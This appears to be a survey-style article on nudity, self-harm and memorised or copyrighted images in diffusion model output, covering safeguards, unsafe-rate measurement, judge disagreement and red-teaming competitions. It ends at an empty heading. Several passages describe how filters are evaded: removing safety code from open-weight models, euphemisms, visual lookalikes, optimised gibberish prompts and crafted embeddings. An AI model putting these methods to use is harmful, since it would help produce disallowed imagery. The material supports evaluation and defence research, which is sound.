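# Nudity, self-harm and memorised or copyrighted images in the output of text-to-image diffusion models

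## How text-to-image diffusion models work and where safeguards are applied

A text-to-image diffusion model uses neural networks to turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise, like television static, and removes it in small steps until an image remains. The best-known family is Stable Diffusion, which its developers released to the public in 2022. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 are later models.

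Text-to-image diffusion models learn from enormous collections of captioned images. Most of these images come from the web, which contains pornography, gore, private photographs and copyrighted work. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop disallowed output, from filtering the training data to checking the finished image. Even with safeguards, diffusion models still produce nudity, depictions of self-harm, near-copies of training images, and copyrighted characters. Each safeguard acts at a particular point in the making of an image, so this section first explains how images are made.

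### From prompt to picture

When someone types "a lighthouse at dusk", a network called the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers. Together these lists form the text embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, so prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) describes the text encoder as the interface through which every prompt enters the model, and many safeguards act on its output for that reason. The encoder has no list of forbidden words and converts "nude" into numbers in the same way as "lighthouse".

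The other input is a grid of random numbers. In early diffusion models this grid had the same dimensions as the final picture, which made the models slow to train and run. Training the most powerful ones took hundreds of GPU days. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran the diffusion process on compressed images instead. They first trained an autoencoder, in which one half compresses an image into a smaller grid (the latent) and the other half, the decoder, expands the latent back into pixels. If the compression shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model.

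A third network, the denoiser, receives the noisy grid, the number of the current step and the text embedding, and estimates the noise in the grid. It uses cross-attention to take in the text. At each location in the grid, it scores how well the features match each token of the prompt, and mixes in information from the tokens in proportion to their scores. The software then subtracts part of the estimated noise and runs the denoiser again on the slightly cleaner result, repeating this anywhere from a couple of dozen to a thousand times. At the end, the decoder turns the latent into a picture in a single pass.

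### The training objective

The denoiser gets its ability from a surprisingly plain exercise. Developers take a training image, add a known amount of random noise, and adjust the network until it predicts that noise well. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this recipe could produce high-quality images. They mixed image and noise like this:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

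Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the random noise, $x_t$ is the mixture at step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. In the 1,000-step schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the weight on the image is roughly 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000. Almost nothing of the image remains by then, so generation can start from pure noise.

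For a latent model with text, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the text embedding of the image's caption, and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The double bars with the exponent mean the squared error added up over the whole grid, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over training images, noise samples and steps.

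No term in this formula depends on what the picture shows. A network that accurately predicts the noise on a pornographic image scores as well as one that is equally accurate on a picture of a lighthouse. Any separation between allowed and disallowed pictures therefore has to come from the choice of training images or from mechanisms added later.

### Classifier-free guidance

A denoiser that simply follows its training often produces pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly blanked out the label or caption some of the time, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. At generation time the software asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

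$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt, $s$ is the guidance scale, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the estimate that the software actually uses.

Take one number in the grid, and suppose that the network predicts noise of 0.20 there without the prompt and 0.30 with it. The prompt makes a difference of 0.10. At $s=1$ the result is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At $s=7.5$ it is 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95, so the prompt's influence at that spot is seven and a half times as large. At $s=0$ the prompt has no influence at all. (Ho and Salimans wrote the formula with a strength $w$ that equals $s-1$, a regular source of confusion when people compare settings between papers.)

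A higher guidance scale makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and look cleaner, but also makes them less varied. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual range as above 0 and up to 20. The same calculation can also steer a picture away from a description, and several safeguards rely on this.

### Why the same prompt gives different pictures

The prompt fixes the text embedding but not the noise. The software generates the starting grid with a random number generator, and the seed is the number used to initialise it. A different seed gives a different starting grid, so the denoiser sharpens different faint shapes, and the lighthouse might appear further to the left or on a cliff. The sampling procedure of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last, and the seed determines that noise too. With the same seed,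 model, prompt and settings, the software should produce the same picture again. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026), a study of prompts that combine harmless ideas into unsafe pictures, each test prompt has a permanently assigned seed so that others can reproduce the audit.

The same prompt can produce many different images depending on the random seed, so one acceptable image is weak evidence about the others. If a prompt yields a disallowed image one time in twenty, a tester who tries a single seed will miss it 95% of the time, and one who tries ten seeds will still miss it about 60% of the time.

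### Five places where a safeguard can act

Researchers sort safeguards in slightly different ways. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists filtering of training data, fine-tuning of the model, guidance during generation and filtering of the output, and proposes a method that cleans the prompt, which makes five places to apply a safeguard. In a well-guarded system, developers have already applied the safeguards in the training data and the weights before the lighthouse request arrives.

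**The training data.** Developers can run a classifier over the training images and remove those it flags, so that the model trains on less of the unwanted material. The makers of the first Stable Diffusion chose not to do this, although the creators of their web dataset, LAION-5B, had already labelled images that might be inappropriate. They did filter out explicit images for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours and that the model still produced explicit content. Users cannot turn this safeguard off, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further on the kind of image that the filter removed.

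**The model's weights.** Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Gandikota and colleagues used a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion to compute noise predictions that point away from the concept, then trained a second copy to reproduce them in only 1,000 small updates. To erase an artist's style, they edited the cross-attention weights, which act when the prompt names the artist. They edited the other weights to erase nudity, because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

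An edited model has no separate filter to disable, and in 2023 one team claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights. But *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) examined many erasure methods and concluded that they had not truly erased their targets. Users can also run the unedited original if it is still available. *When Safety Collides* (2026) notes that editing may also lower the quality of harmless images.

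A safeguard can check the prompt before any image is generated and refuse requests for disallowed content. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write image prompts, uses the language model GPT-5.2 for this check. Other methods let the request through but alter the prompt's text embedding. The method proposed by Park and colleagues compares the prompt with pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases and edits the embedding only where it leans towards the unsafe side. Whoever runs the software decides whether to apply these safeguards, which means the provider on a hosted service and the user on a home computer.

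**The denoising steps.** Safety guidance turns the formula for classifier-free guidance against unwanted content. Besides the predictions with and without the prompt, the software asks for one that follows a description $h$ of what the picture should not contain. In the compact form that Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) give in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, it then subtracts the pull of that description:

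$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\hat\epsilon-\gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction at each location, and it is zero wherever the image is not developing towards the unwanted content. In the earlier example, if the prediction for $h$ is 0.28 and $\gamma$ is 5, the correction is 5 × 0.08 = 0.40, and the estimate drops from 0.95 to 0.55. For the lighthouse, the correction should be zero nearly everywhere.

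Schramowski and colleagues, who introduced the technique, described the unwanted content with a list of about twenty terms, including "nudity", "suicide" and "blood". They left the first steps uncorrected to preserve the picture's overall composition. Their method uses what the model has already learned about such images, so it needs no outside classifier. Anyone who runs the generation loop can remove the method by deleting a few lines of code.

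The last safeguard checks the finished image and withholds it if a classifier flags it. Stable Diffusion came with such a checker, which uses CLIP to convert the image into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its content) and compares it with stored embeddings for 17 unsafe concepts. *DiffGuard* (2024) points out that the developers published the 17 embeddings without naming the concepts. The operator also controls this check. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues gave the image generator on lexica.art prompts that they knew the checker would block, and the site returned the images, apparently without restriction.

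### Hosted services and open-weight models

On a hosted service, the user sends a prompt to a company's computers and gets an image back. The company can use all five kinds of safeguard, and the user can influence them only by changing the prompt. With an open-weight model, the user downloads the weights and runs the model on their own hardware. The download keeps only the safeguards that the developers applied to the training data and the weights. The prompt check, the safety guidance and the image check are ordinary code around the model, and the user can leave them out. In *Finding Dori*, a study of memorised training images, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) likewise write that safeguards that act during generation are useful for models behind an online interface, but that anyone with a local copy can easily turn them off.

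Whoever runs an open-weight model can remove its filters, including a company that hosts the model for others. This is why the pictures still came through on Lexica.art, even though it was a hosted service.

Researchers can also learn more from a model whose weights are public, because they can fix the seed, remove one safeguard at a time and see what changes. With a hosted service, they usually see only a picture or a refusal, and they may not be able to tell which safeguard caused the refusal. In the *AtelierEval* tests, the Flux-Pro model refused 5 of 7,200 prompts, and human experts judged all five safe. Access to the weights is a large part of why so many experiments still use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Memorisation studies also use it because, according to Kowalczuk and colleagues, it is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts known to reproduce training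 images. Results on it may not hold for newer models, whose developers have often curated the training data more carefully.

They also don't carry over automatically to every commercial image generator. Some current products are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece and predict each piece from the ones before it. Others combine this approach with diffusion, and some companies don't disclose their design. Checks on the prompt and on the finished image work the same way with any type of generator, but safety guidance needs denoising steps to act on, and outsiders can't always tell whether a product has them.

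## What counts as leaked content and how it is measured

A leak is an output that a safeguard is meant to prevent. It either breaks a rule about content, as when a model draws a nude on a service that forbids nudity, or discloses training data, as when a model produces a near-copy of a photograph it was trained on.

A concept leak is output that shows a general kind of content, such as nudity or self-harm, without matching any particular training image. An instance leak reproduces all or part of a particular training image. Copyrighted characters usually fall under concept leaks, because a new drawing of Elsa from *Frozen* can be recognisable without copying any frame of the film. If a model reproduces a pornographic photograph from its training data, the output both breaks the content rule and discloses data, but it counts as an instance leak because it matches a particular image.

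Anyone who has the picture and the rule can check for a concept leak. Establishing an instance leak requires comparing the picture with the training images, usually using a copy-detection score, but many companies keep their training data private.

The definition also assumes that a safeguard is in place. Researchers often switch safeguards off to see what the model produces without them. For example, Leng, Chu and colleagues disabled every external safety mechanism on the seven models they compared in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026). Images from such a test show what a safeguard would have to catch, but they aren't evidence that a safeguard failed.

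### Three hard cases

Whether a generated nude counts as a leak depends on the rules of the service. A reclining nude in the style of the Renaissance can be a leak in a children's app but what the customer wanted in a painting tool for adults. Schramowski and colleagues offered their safety guidance in four strengths and noted that the weakest may leave nudity in oil paintings untouched. A nudity detector can't determine whether such a picture is a leak, because it checks for exposed anatomy and not for whether the service allows it. If the picture closely matches one painting in the training data, it may be an instance leak even on a service that allows nudes.

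A generic photograph of a famous person is harder to classify. A model trained on thousands of pictures of a president can produce a new one that matches none of them, so there is no instance leak. There is a concept leak only if the rules forbid pictures of that person, as some do. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew up 14 categories of risky content from the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies, and these include political figures and cartoon characters. The two kinds of leak are harder to tell apart for obscure people. If the training data contain only one photograph of someone, a recognisable picture of that person will probably look a lot like that photograph.

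A near-copy of a harmless stock photo, such as a picture of a bowl of lemons, breaks no content rule, and any sensible content classifier will pass it. It is still an instance leak if the developer has tried to prevent copying, and the photographer may care about it a great deal. A model could produce only copies of harmless photographs and still be rated perfectly safe on the measure that most studies report.

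### The unsafe rate

That measure is the unsafe rate, the share of generated images that a stated judge calls unsafe on a stated set of prompts. The judge is the classifier or person that makes the decision. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, write the rate as

$$q_G(\theta;\pi)=\Pr_{t\sim\pi,\;y\sim f_\theta(\cdot\mid t)}\left[G(y)=1\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the pool of prompts, $t$ is a prompt drawn from it (not a denoising step), $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the image it generates, and $G$ is the judge, which returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. In practice researchers generate many images and divide the number flagged by the total. The result depends on the prompts, the judge and the model, as well as on chance.

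The prompts matter enormously. Friedrich and colleagues tested each of their models on 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 that aim at unsafe content. For one model, the judge flagged 12 images from the harmless prompts and 1,644 from the others. That makes 1,656 out of 10,000, or 16.6%. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the same model would have scored about 9.7%, and with harmless prompts alone 1.2%. (The paper calls all 9,000 prompts adversarial. This is a loose use of the word, since a substantial portion came from sites such as civitai.com, where they reflect what real users ask for.)

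The reported rate also depends on whether images or prompts are counted. Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if either was risky. If each image independently had a 30% chance of being risky, 51% of prompts would count as successes on average, though only 30% of images would be risky. Papers report both kinds of figure as percentages, so they are easy to confuse.

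The same prompt can also produce safe or unsafe images depending on the random seed. When Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of their prompts with 16 seeds each on a single model, 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and about 40% did so for only some seeds. An unsafe rate of 16.6% therefore doesn't mean that 16.6% of the prompts always produce unsafe images and the rest never do.

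The model's contribution is the hardest to interpret, because a model can score well simply by failing to produce usable images. Leng and colleagues gave 50 linguistically complicated prompts from the web forum 4chan to two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and to five multimodal language models that can generate images. About 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged, showing garbled patterns or only the words of the prompt. Moderation API, the automated service used to judge the images, labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

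Leng and colleagues then replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, and the share of damaged images hardly changed (75.5%), so the damage didn't come from a safeguard reacting to forbidden words. They also translated another set of unsafe prompts into Chinese. On these, both diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero because they couldn't interpret the prompts. A low unsafe rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is well protected or performs poorly.

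### The I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues collected the best-known set of test prompts, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), in September and October 2022, soon after Stable Diffusion's release. They used 26 keywords and phrases to describe seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They searched for each keyword or phrase on Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. They took the prompts of the top 250 images from each search and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates.

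Many of the prompts look innocent because Lexica's search matched the keyword to the images rather than the prompt text. An automated text-rating service rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. A filter that blocks rude words would have let nearly all of them through.

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt using Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safety measures, and their judges classified 39% of the images as inappropriate. The figure ranged from 34% for harassment and for illegal activity to 52% for shocking images, with self-harm at 40% and sexual content at 35%. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, the figure was 29% on the sexual prompts but 40% overall.

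The I2P prompts were chosen because Stable Diffusion had already made pictures from them that resembled the keywords, so a high rate was to be expected, and the 39% figure does not measure the risk that an ordinary user ran in 2022. One of the two judges also flagged harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues put its false alarm rate at roughly 9%, the overall rate that remained under their strongest safety guidance. I2P did show that a model could produce many disturbing images from prompts that contained no obvious warning sign.

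Researchers still use I2P (Leng and colleagues took 220 of their prompts from it), but newer prompt sets produce risky images far more often. Zhang and colleagues found that 32.0% of the images from I2P prompts were risky, against 74.1% for their own set. They had selected their prompts for this by running candidates through Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarding those that failed to produce the intended content. The rate measured with one prompt set is a very poor guide to the rate with another.

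### How a judge turns an image into a label

Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. Both became standard in later work.

NudeNet detects exposed body parts in an image and gives each one a confidence score. Researchers choose which body parts count as nudity and how high the score must be, so two papers that both use NudeNet can define nudity differently. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) sets the confidence threshold at 0.6.

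Q16 covers a broader range of content. Like the Stable Diffusion checker, it compares the image's CLIP embedding with stored ones, in this case one for acceptable images and one for unacceptable ones. Its standard for what is unacceptable comes from a collection of pictures that people in the United States had rated from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). Pictures with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate. The collection contained almost no explicit nudity, so Q16 is poor at recognising pornography, which is why Schramowski and colleagues added NudeNet.

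Filters that catch one kind of risky image can miss most images of another kind. Zhang and colleagues attached different image filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the prompts that still produced risky pictures. Without a filter, 97.6% of the prompts for explicit pornography and 84.6% of those for weapons and conflict produced them. A CLIP-based filter for sexual content cut the pornography figure to 17.2% but left weapons and conflict at 81.6%. The Q16 filter cut weapons and conflict to 36.5% but left pornography at 83.4%.

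Many newer judges are vision-language models, which take an image and written instructions and answer in words. LlavaGuard labels an image safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of nine categories, including nudity, self-harm and animal cruelty. LlamaGuard-3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2 classify images in a similar way but under different policies. Some researchers use a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o instead.

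People also disagree about which images are unsafe, so their labels are not a firm standard for checking this software. For *UnsafeBench*, a benchmark of image classifiers (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three of the paper's authors used the same written definitions to label 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or impossible to classify. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which counts as moderate.

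The classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested did reasonably well on sexual and shocking images, with an average F1 score close to 0.8. (F1 combines the share of unsafe images that a classifier flags with the share of flagged images that are in fact unsafe, and a perfect score is 1.) For self-harm, hate and harassment, the average was below 0.6. Classifiers trained only on photographs also did worse on AI-generated images, partly because these often show unsafe content in a painterly style. These results are from 2024, and the tools used to judge images have changed since, but a reported unsafe rate for self-harm still calls for more caution than one for nudity.

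### How far judges disagree

Friedrich and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, having applied four judges to the same images. The first column below covers 10,000 images from a model they trained only on pictures that LlavaGuard classified as safe. The second covers the whole collection of AI-generated pictures from which they drew their training data, and the third covers photographs from the web.

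| Judge | 10,000 images from one model | 7.94 million AI-generated training images | 1.5 million web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3 Vision | 9.2% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 9.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Every row uses the same 10,000 images, yet the highest rate is more than twice the lowest. The margin of error from sampling is under one percentage point, too small to explain the gap. The rates differ because the judges follow different policies, with different thresholds.

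Neither LlamaGuard-3 nor LlavaGuard is consistently stricter, so readers can't convert one classifier's results into the other's. LlamaGuard-3 flagged about ten times as many of the training images as LlavaGuard did, but little more than half as many of the model's outputs. Contamination, the fraction of training images that a stated classifier flags as unsafe, also depends on the classifier. For this collection, it was 12.8% with LlamaGuard-3 and 1.2% with LlavaGuard.

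LlamaGuard-3 and the Stable Diffusion checker both flagged 9.2% of the images, but not necessarily the same ones. The checker concentrates on sexual content. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project in which people searched for prompts that produce harmful images, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe.

Judges agree much better about which of two models is worse. All four gave a lower rate to the model in the table than to one that Friedrich and colleagues trained on the unfiltered collection. Similarly, *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o's and Q16's violence scores across a range of models and settings. That correlation is between overall scores, so the two judges may still disagree about many individual pictures. Even so, a comparison of two models by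 one judge on one prompt set is much more useful than a single percentage.

Such a comparison can be misleading if a safety method relies on the same classifier that later scores it. The 2025 guidance method used NudeNet to steer images away from nudity, and its developers then used NudeNet to measure how well this had worked. A method like that could improve its NudeNet scores without removing much nudity. To check for this, the developers scored the images again with an unrelated classifier. Some of the results differed, but the method still outperformed its rivals.

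All of these judges can also miss images that are harmful because of what they help someone do, such as an illustrated guide to self-harm, which might contain no blood. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, collected images of this kind, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. They ran five dedicated safety detectors on 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful. From the image alone, the best detector caught 44% and LlavaGuard caught 1.6%. This isn't quite a fair test of a classifier built for visible nudity and violence, but it shows that an image judged "safe" can still be harmful in ways outside the judge's list of categories.

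### Seventeen models, 2022 to 2026

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release, with plenty of exceptions (the rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58). Hate and self-harm rose most steeply while nudity stayed flat, which would make sense if developers had filtered sexual images and paid less attention to everything else.

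Friedrich and colleagues caution against taking a higher unsafe rate as evidence that developers have become careless. More capable models make more realistic pictures and follow prompts more closely, and this alone raises the measured rate. The researchers also fine-tuned their own models on a small collection of attractive images that all four judges considered safe, and the unsafe rate rose in every case. They point out that companies have different targets, so one that concentrates on illegal material may meet its own standard and still score badly on a list of nine broad categories.

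The damaged images that Leng and colleagues found make the first of these explanations more plausible. If an older model produces damaged images for difficult prompts and the judge labels them safe, the unsafe rate will rise as models improve, even if no one weakens the safeguards. The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky images for 79.0% of their prompts and the much more capable Stable Diffusion 3 for 92.3%, though the second figure is probably higher partly because Stable Diffusion 3 was also used to select the prompts.

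The survey also used only LlavaGuard to classify images. Nine in ten of its prompts aimed at unsafe content, so its rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Someone who wants unsafe pictures can probably get more of them, and more convincing ones, from a recent open-weight model than from one released in 2022. It is unknown how much of this increase comes from weaker safeguards. To find out, researchers would need to report how many of each model's images were usable, and developers would need to disclose which safeguards they had applied.

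### Classifier labels and legal categories

None of these percentages measures how much of the output is illegal. The most important legal categories are child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people who did not agree to them. Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on such material and could not legally have done so. They warn that their results are not evidence about whether any model produces illegal content, and that finding out would require purpose-built, legally compliant tests and review by qualified experts.

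An image's label may not match its legal status, in either direction. A nude painting of an imaginary adult may trigger NudeNet but be lawful in many countries. A classifier may not distinguish it from an intimate picture of a real woman, which is unlawful because of who she is and because she never consented, facts that the pixels don't show. The category that Zhang and colleagues call copyright infringement has the same limitation. Their judge checks whether a recognisable character or logo appears in the picture, whereas a court would also consider who owns the rights, how someone used the image and whether an exception applies.

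## What makes a prompt adversarial

An adversarial prompt is one that someone chooses or builds to obtain output that a safeguard should prevent. It works if the safeguard lets it through and the resulting image is still of the disallowed kind.

*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, defines a successful prompt for systems that check both the prompt and the finished image. The prompt must pass the first check, the image must pass the second, a separate judge must find the image harmful, and the image must match the forbidden request that the tester started from. A disguised request for gore that passes the prompt check but produces a picture of a garden is therefore not a success. Requiring a match makes sense for a tester who disguises a known request, but it leaves out prompts with no such request behind them, such as many of the I2P prompts. Success is simpler to define for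 concept erasure, where the prompt goes straight to the edited model without any check. The prompt succeeds if the model draws the erased concept.

A prompt that is adversarial for one product can fail against another. *Adversarial Nibbler* ran two freely available text filters over the prompts submitted to its competition. Perspective API, a service that rates comments for toxicity, passed 99.7% of them, while a classifier trained on Reddit posts passed about 46%.

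Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, applied both conditions to I2P. They compared the prompts with a list of 800 words banned on Midjourney, a commercial image service, and found that the list would have blocked 34% of them. From the rest, they kept the roughly 1,000 prompts with at least a 50% estimated chance of producing an inappropriate image. They called these prompts candidates, which is the right term because the word list came from Midjourney and the images from Stable Diffusion, so no single system had both let a prompt through and produced an inappropriate image from it.

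### Accidents, open requests and disguised requests

A harmless prompt can produce an unsafe image that nobody wanted. Brack and colleagues found that ordinary compliments about appearance, combined with words that weren't erotic, reliably produced images of nude women. An unsuspecting user gets such an image by accident, but a tester who reuses the same words because of what they produce is using an adversarial prompt. A text filter can't distinguish the two cases. *DataPerf* (2022), which describes an early version of the Nibbler competition, uses intention to separate benign prompts from subversive ones, which their writers mean to get past a filter.

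An open request to a model without safeguards is different, because there is nothing to get past. When a model has a filter, people often try to get past it with indirect requests in ordinary words. They expect the filter to block a certain term, so they use a euphemism or describe something that will look the same in a picture. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) sorted the strategies of Nibbler participants and found that coded language and visual lookalikes appear mostly in deliberate attempts. Vague wording, double meanings and negation also appear in everyday prompts, so they can produce unsafe images by accident.

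Testers can also use software to search for adversarial prompts. The software tries many variations of a prompt and keeps those that come closer to a goal, such as an image that the judge will label disallowed. The resulting text may read normally or look like gibberish. Few people would think of typing the gibberish themselves, but anyone who had seen it could paste it in.

A tester can bypass the text encoder and give the denoiser a text embedding of their own making. Unlike the encoder's output, this embedding need not correspond to any sequence of tokens. Such tests help show what remains in a model's weights, but they are poor evidence about what the public can get out of it, because a normal hosted service doesn't accept embeddings as input.

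Researchers also use "adversarial" for prompts that have nothing to do with safeguards. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes targeted attacks, meant to produce disallowed content, from untargeted ones, meant only to make the model draw the wrong thing. In one study of untargeted attacks, adding five random characters to a prompt changed the picture considerably.

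Tampering with the model itself is a separate problem, because the user need not do anything adversarial. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an altered model can produce unsafe images from harmless prompts, such as a request for a photo of a cat.

### What testers can learn with different kinds of access

Zhang, Hu and colleagues divide testers by what they know about the model. White-box testers have its architecture and weights, while black-box testers see only its output. Ordinary users also see only the output, but they deserve a separate category because they usually type a few prompts by hand and know little about the safeguards.

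A tester with the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make an edited model draw an erased concept. Finding one shows that the erasure is incomplete. It doesn't show that a company's product built on the same model would produce the image, since the product may also check prompts and images. Finding none is weaker evidence that the erasure worked, because a better search might succeed.

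A tester who sees only the outputs of a hosted service is testing the system the company runs. A leak shows that the combined safeguards failed for that prompt on that day, but the result may not hold later. The Nibbler organisers declined to compare the models in their competition partly because the companies could change them and their filters at any time.

Tests by ordinary users show what images people can get with everyday language, whether deliberately or by accident. If the participants are looking for failures, the tests can't measure how often those failures occur in normal use.

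More access to a model doesn't always produce prompts that work better on a system with safety checks. Jin and colleagues tested several attack methods against a language model that checked the prompts and a classifier that checked the images. One white-box method got fewer than 1% of its prompts past both, because the language model easily spotted their random-looking tokens. The same prompts might have worked well on a model without these checks.

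### Adversarial Nibbler and its successor

*Adversarial Nibbler* is the main case of people testing image models with everyday language. Its organisers, from Google, several universities and the benchmarking group MLCommons, ran the first round as a public competition from July to October 2023. They wanted "implicitly adversarial" prompts, which look safe but produce unsafe images.

A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. Participants who found an unsafe image could submit it and answer four questions: what strategy the prompt used, what the image showed, what kind of harm it contained, and which group it targeted. Five trained raters then judged the prompt and the image separately. The participant earned 0.2 leaderboard points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the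 image unsafe, and could earn a bonus for variety.

In that round, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 images. The participants labelled 55% of the images sexually explicit, 27% stereotyped, 21% violent and 2% hateful (they could choose more than one label). They reported no particular strategy for half of the submissions. Other submissions used coded language, or harmless red liquids that look like blood in a picture. The organisers also learned from the participants' comments that models often ignore words such as "not" and draw what the prompt rules out.

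At least three of the five raters found sexual content in 769 images, close to the participants' 821, but they found stereotypes in only 3 images, compared with the 407 that participants had reported. The organisers suspect that people's views of a stereotype depend heavily on their background, and they acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants.

The competition was designed to collect innocent-looking prompts, but the raters did not consider all of them innocent. The published percentages imply that about 470 of the submissions (31%) combined a prompt that most raters called safe with an image that most did not. The number rises to about 860 (56%) if the prompt only has to get past the organisers' own text classifiers. Most of the difference comes from prompts whose unsafe meaning people recognised but the classifiers missed. Many of the successful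 submissions were therefore recognisable attempts to fool a filter.

One participant tried 7,161 prompts and submitted 566 images, about 37% of the total. The organisers reduced this person's weight in parts of their analysis, but the percentages for each kind of harm seem to include every submission. The large share of sexual images may therefore be due in large part to one person. Judging by website traffic, over 70% of participants were in North America or Europe, and hardly any were in Africa. The competition continued, and after four rounds Quaye and colleagues counted 6,105 prompts, or 3,748 without duplicates.

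*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) took the same interface to universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, Karnataka and Punjab, where students submitted 26,139 images. Only 83 of their prompts also appear in the Nibbler collection. Stereotypes were the most common complaint, and sexual images were rare. Geography may not be the only reason for these results, since the students had attended workshops on AI safety and their supervisors encouraged them to draw on local life. The work could be distressing. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

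Some of the students objected to pictures that few content policies would cover. In Nigeria, participants flagged an image of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft. In Ghana, a participant objected to a picture of Ga people fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond to such objections.

Many students mixed English with a local language. To find out whether this helps prompts get past text filters, Rastogi and colleagues compared mixed prompts with their English translations. Mixing languages made one filter, Perspective API, less consistent but hardly changed how many prompts it flagged. The filter passed about a quarter of the mixed prompts whose English translations it flagged, but it also flagged some mixed prompts whose translations it passed. Of all the prompts, 5.3% escaped only in the mixed version and 5.0%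 escaped only in English.

### Attack success rate and its pitfalls

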